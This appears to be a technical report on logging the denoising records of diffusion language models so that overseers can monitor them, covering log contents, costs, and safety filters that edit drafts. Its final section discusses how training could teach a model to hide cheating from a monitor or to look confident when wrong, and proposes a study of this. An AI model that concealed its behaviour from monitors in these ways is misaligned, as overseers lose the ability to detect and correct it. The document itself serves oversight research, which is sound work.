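Temperature also affects the self-conditioning vectors that are fed back into the model. The code in Hugging Face's Transformers library (2026) divides the scores by the temperature before computing these vectors from them. If the network's prediction before this step is 90% for one token and 10% for another, the second token makes up 6% of the vector at a temperature of 0.8. At 0.4, it makes up only 0.4%, so a log with the 3% cutoff that Engels and colleagues used would omit it.

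A logged probability is hard to interpret without the temperature. Even with the temperature, a reader who has only the top few tokens' probabilities can recover the original ratio between any two of them, but not the original probabilities, because those depend on the whole vocabulary. Also logging the probabilities from before the temperature adjustment solves this.

The sampler may not have used the temperature in a user's request. According to *DiffusionGemma*, SGLang's guide to running the model on its server, the server accepts a temperature setting but ignores it.

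Given the same predictions, a sampler with a looser entropy bound commits more tokens per step, so its log is shorter, with more ties and usually more revisions. If runs with different bounds share a seed and temperature, their predictions are identical at the first step and diverge from the second.

### The step limit and early stopping

Lowering DiffusionGemma's step limit shortens the log and makes the temperature fall faster. If a run reaches the limit, the sampler returns its top predictions whether or not they have settled.

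The output has no field that shows whether a canvas settled or ran out of steps, but a user can sometimes infer this from the average number of tokens per pass, which Transformers reports with padding excluded. If a one-canvas answer has 240 tokens and the average is 5, the run took 48 passes and probably reached the step limit. For longer answers, the average can hide a single canvas that never settled.

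The best evidence on step counts comes from TRE, the training-free error detector, which Weng and colleagues tested at both 128 and 64 steps. With 64 steps, its AUROC was 0.4 to 4.3 points higher in five of six cases and 4.0 points lower in the sixth, LLaDA on CommonsenseQA. The shorter record was evidently just as useful for detecting errors. Weng and colleagues also report that TRE remained competitive at different answer lengths and performed well on average with four "remasking strategies". In work on LLaDA, that term usually means the rule for choosing which predictions to keep, not reopening committed tokens.

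All the main runs in these tests used a temperature of zero, so they don't show how random draws affect the detector. Each AUROC also compares answers produced under the same settings, so it doesn't show whether one cutoff works across settings. With fewer steps, the sampler commits more tokens at once with less context for each, which may raise their entropy, so an overseer's cutoff that works at 128 steps could flag too many answers at 64.

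Early stopping removes the steps after the text appears to have settled. Setting DiffusionGemma's confidence threshold close to zero effectively turns it off. The log then always covers 48 steps and shows whether the text would have changed again, but generation takes about four times the usual compute.

Hugging Face's documentation, *DiffusionGemma* (2026), states that sampling stops only when the accepted canvas stays the same, but the code compares the network's top predictions, including those at positions the sampler rejected. Reconstructing the stopping step from accepted tokens alone may therefore give the wrong step.

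When several answers run in one batch, the Transformers code keeps calling the sampler for finished answers until the slowest one is done, then discards the extra results. A hook on the acceptance function would record those calls as if they had affected the text, so a log from a batched run has to end each answer's record at the step where that answer stopped. Asaria and colleagues ran one answer at a time, so their measurements are unaffected.

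### Freezing and the random seed

When a sampler freezes tokens once it accepts them, the log contains no revisions, but the mistakes that revision would have fixed stay in the text. Pynadath and colleagues showed this in a simulation with loose entropy bounds.

Logging the network's probabilities at frozen positions may recover some of the lost information. DiffusionGemma was trained to predict the right token at every position, so its predictions at frozen positions should still be meaningful. If the sampler froze "Yes" and the network later assigns 95% probability to "No" at that position, the log shows the correction that the sampler prevented. This works less well for masked models, which were trained to predict tokens only at masked positions.

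A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a program uses. In DiffusionGemma, those numbers determine the starting canvas, the token drawn at each position and the noise that replaces rejected tokens. Across five seeds, Asaria and colleagues found that a task's average $\tau_b$ had a standard deviation of only 0.014 to 0.050. But each average covers 20 prompts, so individual runs can differ much more.

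A seed is worth storing for reruns, but it doesn't replace a log, because an operator can't reliably regenerate the record from the seed and settings alone. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) describes a method of drawing tokens that has the same probabilities as the one in Transformers but uses the random numbers differently, so the same seed will almost certainly give different runs in the two libraries. Other answers in the batch can also change which random numbers an answer gets, and small rounding differences between machines can change a draw.

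### Safety filters that edit the drafts

Most safety filters check a finished text, but some act during denoising. The record then contains the filter's decisions as well as the model's.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, describe a filter of this kind that needs no retraining. The operator collects 500 to 1,000 examples of text that the model shouldn't write. During an early window of steps, the filter estimates which token would fill each position if the current canvas came from one of those examples, and moves the model's prediction away from it:

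$$p_{\text{adjusted}}=p+w\,(p-u).$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction, $u$ is the estimate from the unsafe examples, and $w$ increases with the canvas's similarity to those examples. Suppose $p$ is 50% for "mix", 40% for "call" and 10% for everything else, while $u$ is 90%, 5% and 5%, respectively. With $w=0.5$, the adjusted probabilities are 30% for "mix", 57.5% for "call" and 12.5% for everything else.

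The sampler then uses the adjusted numbers. In a masked model, it may commit "call" immediately, so the log contains no revision and the token looks like the model's own first choice. In LLaDA and Dream, the adjustment can also change the commitment order, because their samplers rank positions by confidence.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, October 2026) limited the adjustment to risky positions. The researchers first averaged the model's hidden activations over harmful responses and over safe ones. At each step, the filter then adjusts a position only if its activations are closer to the harmful average than to the safe one. In masked models, the filter checks only positions that are still masked. In uniform-state models, it checks every position, including those with accepted tokens, where it can cause a revision that looks exactly like a correction by the model.

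To mark these entries, the log needs only one bit per position for whether the filter acted (32 bytes per step for a 256-token canvas) and one number per step for the strength of the adjustment. It should also store the top token before and after the adjustment, which takes no extra model pass because the filter computes its adjustment from the model's prediction. If the two tokens differ, the filter probably caused the change.

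The marks cover only the filter's direct effects. Once "call" is on the canvas, the model may revise other words to fit it, and those later changes will have no mark. An investigator has to rerun the model with the filter off to see what it would have written by itself.

A filter can also change which predictions the sampler commits. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied how LLaDA and Dream respond to harmful requests. They looked for signs of refusal, such as "sorry", among the model's predictions and among its commitments:

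| Answers | Refusal signal in predictions | Refusal committed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all the unsafe answers had a refusal signal that a log of probabilities would have shown but a log of commitments would have missed. Nearly all the safe answers had it too, so its presence alone doesn't separate the two groups, but it lasted about three times as long in LLaDA's safe answers as in its unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues therefore built a filter that commits refusal words early if they persist. A log from this system needs a flag on each commitment the filter forced.

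More generally, whoever controls the sampler can also overwrite commitments, so a log is only as trustworthy as the party that produced it.

### What a useful log contains

For each answer, a log should record:

- the exact version of the model, the sampler and the program running them
- all the settings in force, including those of any safety filter
- the random seed and the other answers in the batch
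- whether each canvas ended because it had settled or because it reached the step limit.

The settings need their own entry because the model's name doesn't determine them. For example, the hosting company Baseten starts DiffusionGemma with vLLM's default generation settings instead of those in the model's configuration file.

For each step, the log should contain the canvas the network received, the positions the sampler accepted, and the entropy and most likely tokens at every position. It should record whether the probabilities were taken before or after the temperature adjustment.

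The log should also record why the sampler reopened each position. In masked models, the reason might be a random choice, low confidence or a filter. For DiffusionGemma, a program can use the entropies to determine whether entropy rose at that position or other positions used up more of the 0.1-nat cap. The log should list new draws at accepted positions separately.

### What the log costs

The table gives the storage for one 256-token canvas, at 4 bytes per token and 2 bytes per probability or entropy. One KB is 1,000 bytes, and the figures are rounded.

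| What the log keeps | 12 steps | 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | 1 KB | 1 KB |
| Accepted positions | 0.4 KB | 1.5 KB |
| Entropies | 6 KB | 25 KB |
| Token canvases | 12 KB | 49 KB |
| Top 8 tokens with probabilities | 147 KB | 590 KB |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 1.6 GB | 6.4 GB |

Logging the top eight tokens takes 6.8 MB for an answer of 46 canvases at 12 steps per canvas, which is about DiffusionGemma's average number of canvases on competitive programming problems. A service that wrote a million of these answers a day would have to store 6.8 TB a day. That would be a real expense, but probably a small one compared with the cost of generating the text.

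Reading is the larger burden. For the programming problems, a monitor must read about 140,000 tokens, instead of 11,600, to cover all 12 versions of each canvas. If it also reads all eight candidates at each position, it reads 96 times the length of the answer, not counting the probabilities.

An operator could store everything and have a monitor read the drafts only when something else raises suspicion. A program that uses less compute than the monitor could also scan every log for positions where the top prediction changed. Both approaches reduce the compute needed to read the logs, but the first misses cases where the drafts are the only warning.

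### What libraries and services return

Few programs return anything close to this log by default. The table compares the Mercury service with three open programs that can run DiffusionGemma. Inception's *Streaming & Diffusion* describes Mercury's options.

| Program or service | Final text | Intermediate text | Confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Yes | Top predictions at each step, through an add-on | Through a custom add-on |
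| vLLM | Yes, one canvas at a time | No | Only in a separate example server |
| SGLang | Yes, one canvas at a time | No | No, the server rejects the request |
| Mercury | Yes | Yes, as an option | None documented |

In Transformers, the standard output has fields for scores and hidden states, but Hugging Face lists both as unused. To see the drafts, a user attaches a streamer, a small program that receives output while the model is running. The source code also lets a custom streamer receive the scores for the whole vocabulary at every step. A program could use these scores to calculate the entropies and keep only the top eight tokens.

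vLLM keeps the canvas and the self-conditioning data in graphics memory and overwrites them at each step. A developer, Solmaz, had to modify the program to display the canvases. A vLLM recipe does include an example server that reads the probabilities at chosen positions after one denoising step, so the program can pass this information on. But the server isn't one of vLLM's standard interfaces. mistral.rs' *Block-diffusion models*, the guide to another open program, likewise describes output that arrives only after a whole block has settled.

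The drafts a program displays may not be the canvases that the network used. Google's *Generate DiffusionGemma output with Hugging Face Transformers* presents the standard streamer as a way to see the intermediate state. But the streamer, like the viewer that Engels and colleagues built, displays the network's top predictions, not the mix of drawn tokens and noise that the network receives next. Its output therefore records predictions rather than commitments, and could show a complete, readable sentence when the sampler has accepted only the full stop.

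Mercury's option is harder to assess. When a user turns on "diffusing", the service repeatedly sends the full text as the model refines it. Inception describes the feature as a way to visualise the process. LiteLLM, a library for connecting to many AI services, lists this option and a summary of the model's reasoning among Mercury 2's parameters, but no way to request token probabilities. The drafts might show that an answer changed, but they don't come with a documented list of accepted positions, and an outsider can't tell whether any steps are missing.

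A true trace contains every state the model used, in order. With open weights, a reader can check this by giving the network a saved canvas and the previous step's saved predictions, then comparing its new predictions with the next entry in the log. They should match apart from rounding, because the network makes its predictions before the sampler draws anything. If the log keeps only the top eight tokens, the match will be less exact.

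The reader also has to restore the temperature. To continue a 48-step run after its fourth step, they would set the step limit to 44 and the starting temperature to about 0.77, which puts the rest of the run on the original schedule. Outsiders can't run this check on Mercury, so they can't tell whether its drafts record how the text was generated or are only an animation.

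## Could training make the record misleading?

Even a complete and authentic log can mislead an overseer if training has changed what the network predicts at intermediate denoising steps. Researchers have seen this happen to the written reasoning of autoregressive models, but nobody appears to have tested it on denoising records. Whether it would happen there depends on which parts of the record a training method acts on.

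### What training does to written reasoning

In March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker and colleagues, first showed that a model penalised for reasoning that openly planned to cheat could learn to leave out the plan and keep cheating. Developers can also train against the chain of thought by accident, which Anthropic had done repeatedly, according to an April 2026 Redwood Research post cited by Engels and colleagues.

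Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty on the reasoning, has mixed effects on monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small autoregressive models and rewarded them only for correct answers and the right format. They measured monitorability with Guan and colleagues' score, which runs from 0 to 1. The table averages both models' results on science, code and general knowledge.

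| Training data | Gain within 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds mixed | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains come from the best checkpoint in that period, so chance variation probably inflates them a little. The averages also don't show some losses. After training on science, one of the models became slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder on code and on tests of deliberate underperformance. Later training on instruction-following raised the two models' peak scores from 0.54 to 0.64 and from 0.42 to 0.57.

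Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to lower entropy in the models' responses and more attention to the prompt. They found no sign that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. In a diffusion model, lower entropy would probably also shorten the record, as it did in DiffusionGemma's second training stage. Training that made the final text easier to monitor could therefore leave an overseer with fewer drafts.

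### Four pressures on a denoising record

Penalizing a model's written reasoning directly affects the words that a monitor reads. A denoising record also contains confidences, revisions and a commitment order, and training aimed at something else can change these as a side effect.

| Pressure | What receives a training signal | Does commitment order receive one? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | Probabilities of the tokens written | No |
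| Reward for speed | Confidences or the number of steps | Only if a trained policy picks positions |
| Trained unmasking policy | Choices of position, or just a threshold | Yes if the policy picks positions, no if it sets a threshold |
| Detector used as a reward or data filter | Tokens in the favoured runs, or the features the detector reads | Only if the training loss includes it |

Training can change the commitment order even where the last column is "no". When a fixed confidence rule determines the order, any training that changes the model's confidences can change the order too.

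### Rewarding the answer

Lu and colleagues show how a reward for the final answer reaches DiffusionGemma's weights. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the reinforcement-learning part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}w_j\sum_{i\in P_j}\ln p(y_i).$$

Here $w_j$ is the reward for answer $j$ minus the average for the group, $P_j$ is the set of positions used for training, $y_i$ is the token written at position $i$, and $N$ is the total number of these positions. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in right answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable. The loss has no term for when the sampler accepted a token or whether it changed.

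The drafts may drift during training because the reward doesn't depend on them. Engels and colleagues warn that extensive training on outcomes could make the information passed between steps much harder to read. Lu and colleagues found a possible safeguard. Training with their reward slightly lowered accuracy on answers with written reasoning, which the reward didn't score. The drop disappeared when they added a penalty for moving away from the probabilities of an earlier checkpoint. However, they had to remove a small part of the original training to fit the penalty in memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. They also measured accuracy, not the readability of the drafts. But the penalty covers the whole vocabulary on partly denoised canvases, so it should also help keep the confidences in the record close to those of the earlier model.

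TraceRL, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, trains the intermediate steps directly. Leaving out two terms that limit the size of each update, it maximises

$$\sum_{t}\frac{1}{|\tau(t)|}\sum_{k\in\tau(t)}\frac{\pi_\theta(o_k\mid\tau(1{:}t-1))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_k\mid\tau(1{:}t-1))}\,A.$$

The set $\tau(t)$ contains the tokens filled at step $t$, $\tau(1{:}t-1)$ contains those filled earlier, and $A$ is again the reward relative to other answers. The fraction compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that wrote the answer.

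Suppose a masked model fills in "3 times 17" at step 2 and "No" at step 3, and the answer is correct. TraceRL makes "No" more probable on a canvas that already contains the factors. A method that masks the finished answer at random might instead train "No" on a canvas without the factors, which never occurred during sampling. But TraceRL trains only the tokens chosen at each step. The confidence rule chooses the positions, so TraceRL has no term for the probability of filling in the factors first.

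Training hardly changed the record's length in these experiments. On MATH-500, a 4-billion-parameter model committed 2.28 tokens per step before training and 2.63 after, which Wang and colleagues attribute to greater confidence. Its answers also became longer, so the average number of steps fell only from 240 to 229. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average number of steps rose from 228 to 240. Both models write in blocks of four tokens, so training could do little to change the commitment order.

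*Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) rewards intermediate denoising steps as well as the final answer. This treats the drafts more like a chain of thought that developers grade. If a wrong first guess lowers the reward, the model may learn to avoid showing one, even when it still needs several steps to find the answer.

### Rewarding speed

A reward for fewer steps penalises a model as much for hesitating over a difficult fact as for hesitating over a comma. The error detectors rely on hesitation over facts, so they could lose their signal even if the model makes just as many mistakes. DiffusionGemma's joint training for speed and quality could have had this effect, but nobody appears to have compared error detectors before and after it.

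Training can also reduce the number of steps without rewarding speed. In *DiFFPO*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA 8B on correct answers with no penalty for length. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, the average number of steps fell from 212 to 39 and accuracy rose from 23% to 47%. On GSM8K, the number of steps fell from 98 to 58. The answers also became shorter, which explains part of the drop.

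Zhao and colleagues then trained the entropy bound along with the model. A small add-on uses the prompt to set one bound for the whole answer, and training treats that number as an extra token. This cut the steps on GSM8K to 44 with no loss of accuracy. The sampler still takes the lowest-entropy positions first, so the add-on affects how many tokens the sampler accepts at once but not how it ranks them. Two logs from the same model may have different bounds, and a reader who doesn't know this could mistake a looser bound for greater confidence.

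### Training the choice of positions

Commitment order itself becomes a target of training in Chen, Ratliff and colleagues (2025), in *dUltra*. They add a planner to LLaDA 8B that gives each open position $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being filled. The probability of a particular choice of positions is

$$\pi_{\text{select}}=\prod_{i\in\text{filled}}q_i\prod_{i\in\text{left open}}(1-q_i).$$

If three positions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being filled, the chance of filling only the first two is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.65. Training multiplies this by the probability of the tokens written there, and makes the whole sequence of choices more likely when the answer gets an above-average reward. The reward combines correctness, a low step count, and the probability an autoregressive teacher assigns to the text.

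The planner starts by imitating a confidence rule but can then depart from it. In one early version, it learned never to fill any position. Chen and colleagues fixed this by ignoring answers with below-average rewards.

They also ran the jointly trained network with a confidence rule instead of its planner. The table compares this with the original LLaDA under a confidence rule, with blocks of 32 tokens.

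| Model and rule | HumanEval | Steps | MBPP | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA, confidence rule | 33.5% | 63 | 37.8% | 50 |
| Trained LLaDA, planner | 35.9% | 24 | 37.0% | 20 |
| Trained LLaDA, confidence rule | 23.8% | 16 | 20.4% | 12 |

In the last row, the network's confidences were high enough for it to finish in about a quarter of the original number of steps, but its answers were correct much less often. The confidences had evidently become a worse guide to when a token was safe to commit. They are no longer needed for this once the planner controls the order, and the rewards for speed and for output the teacher rates highly may have pushed them up.

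The planner hasn't produced very strange orders so far. In Chen and colleagues' two examples, it mostly worked from left to right, though in code it sometimes jumped to function signatures, loops and return statements. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) finds that the planner's programs are similar in structure to programs written with left-to-right decoding. But the rewards gave the planner no incentive to hide anything, so these results are weak evidence about how a planner trained against a monitor would behave.

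### Rewarding a clean record

The closest parallel to Baker and colleagues' experiment would be to penalise a diffusion model whenever a detector flags its denoising record. With Lu and colleagues' loss, the penalty would act on the tokens in flagged runs. A developer could also train directly on the features the detector uses. If the detector is based on entropy, this would lower the entropies whether or not the answers improved.

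Two published methods come close to this kind of training, though neither was meant to defeat a monitor. *Time Is a Feature* rewards consistency during a run, because correct answers tend to vary less in meaning from step to step. Suppose the draft answers in four steps are 12, 9, 8 and 8. The entropy of their frequencies is 1.04 nats. A run with 8 at every step has an entropy of zero, but so does a run with 9 at every step, so a reward for consistency alone can't distinguish them. One version of the method trains without correct answers, and another combines the consistency reward with a reward for correctness.

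*Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) uses the record more extensively. Its method, CAPR, tracks each position's confidence, entropy and stability during training. It makes stable predictions more probable and unstable ones less probable, then branches the run halfway through and drops the branches that look least settled. These mechanisms are switched off after training, but Khandelwal and Gupta say the model's weights have by then absorbed the signal from them. CAPR raised LLaDA 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.4%, so the trained model's runs may look more settled partly because the model has improved. The training may also teach the model to look settled when it is wrong, and the accuracy results can't separate these two effects.

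Using a detector only to filter training data is gentler but has a similar problem. Suppose 200 of 1,000 saved runs contain an error, and a detector flags 60% of those and 5% of the good ones. The filter leaves 760 good runs and 80 bad ones, so the share of bad runs falls from 20% to 9.5%. But the only errors left for a model to imitate are the kinds this detector misses.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model against a monitor of its denoising trajectory and then checked whether the record still revealed the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

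### Would a fixed confidence rule resist concealment?

One argument suggests that training would not make the record misleading. Under a fixed rule, the network can change the commitment order only by changing its confidences. The sampler uses the same confidences to avoid mismatches like "New Angeles" and to decide when to stop, so a network that distorted them would tend to write worse text and lose reward. Nobody has tested this argument or the objections to it below.

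The argument is strongest for large changes. Dream's accuracy on GSM8K was less than half as high in random order as in confidence order, so rearranging everything would greatly reduce accuracy. But a model may need to move only a few tokens to hide something. In the delay test from *Answer First, Reason Later*, delaying one reasoning token barely changed LLaDA 8B's accuracy, and delaying the answer improved it. The sampler imposed these delays, so the test doesn't show whether the network could distort its own confidences to move those tokens without losing accuracy.

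A separately learned policy also avoids this drawback, because it can hold back a token to which the network gives 99% probability without changing the network's predictions. Fox and colleagues have shown that a learned order can beat confidence rules when there are very few steps, so quality doesn't always depend on following confidence. If the main network stayed fixed during training, an overseer who logs the confidences could still notice that the sampler had held back a near-certain token. With joint training, the confidences may have changed too, as they seem to have in dUltra.

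The argument also covers only the commitment order, not the content of the drafts. A diffusion model learns to predict the finished text from every level of noise. If its training texts give Sydney as the capital of Australia, it learns to predict "Sydney" from the first step, even if it could name Canberra in another context. The drafts would then contain no sign of the right answer, even though nobody had penalised the record and the model had lost no quality.

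### A controlled study

An experiment could settle much of this with a model that is easy to log, such as LLaDA 8B. It needs a task in which researchers can recognise bad behaviour without looking at the record. Coding problems would work if a model could cheat to pass the visible tests but not a hidden set. From the same starting weights, researchers would train three versions on the same problems:

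- One gets a reward for passing the visible tests.
- Another gets the same reward, minus a penalty when a detector flags its denoising record.
- A control gets the same reward and equally many penalties, assigned at random.

The control matters because any penalty could change the length or confidence of the answers. The researchers would then run a second detector, not used in training or in choosing a checkpoint, on the records of all three versions. It should use different features from the first, since two similar detectors could miss the same cheating runs. For each version, the researchers would set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the honest runs, then compare how many of the cheating runs it catches.

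| Cheating, compared with the control | Detector used in training | Held-out detector | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common | Still works | Still works | The penalty improved behaviour |
| Equally common | Fails | Still works | The model learned to avoid one detector, and the record still contains evidence |
| Equally common | Fails | Fails | The penalty made the record misleading |
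| Less common | Fails | Fails | The model cheats less, but the remaining cases are harder to detect |

Researchers could test whether a fixed confidence rule offers any protection by running the whole study with that rule and again with a jointly trained planner. Each version would need several training runs. When Lu and colleagues repeated one of their recipes with a different seed, maths scores changed by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and the same untrained model's scores differed by up to 2.1 points between machines.

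Engels and colleagues suggest fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising and to keep that reasoning out of its final answer. Researchers would know what the model was hiding, so they could test whether a monitor that reads the drafts finds it. This would test concealment from readers of the final text, whereas the study above tests concealment from readers of the record.
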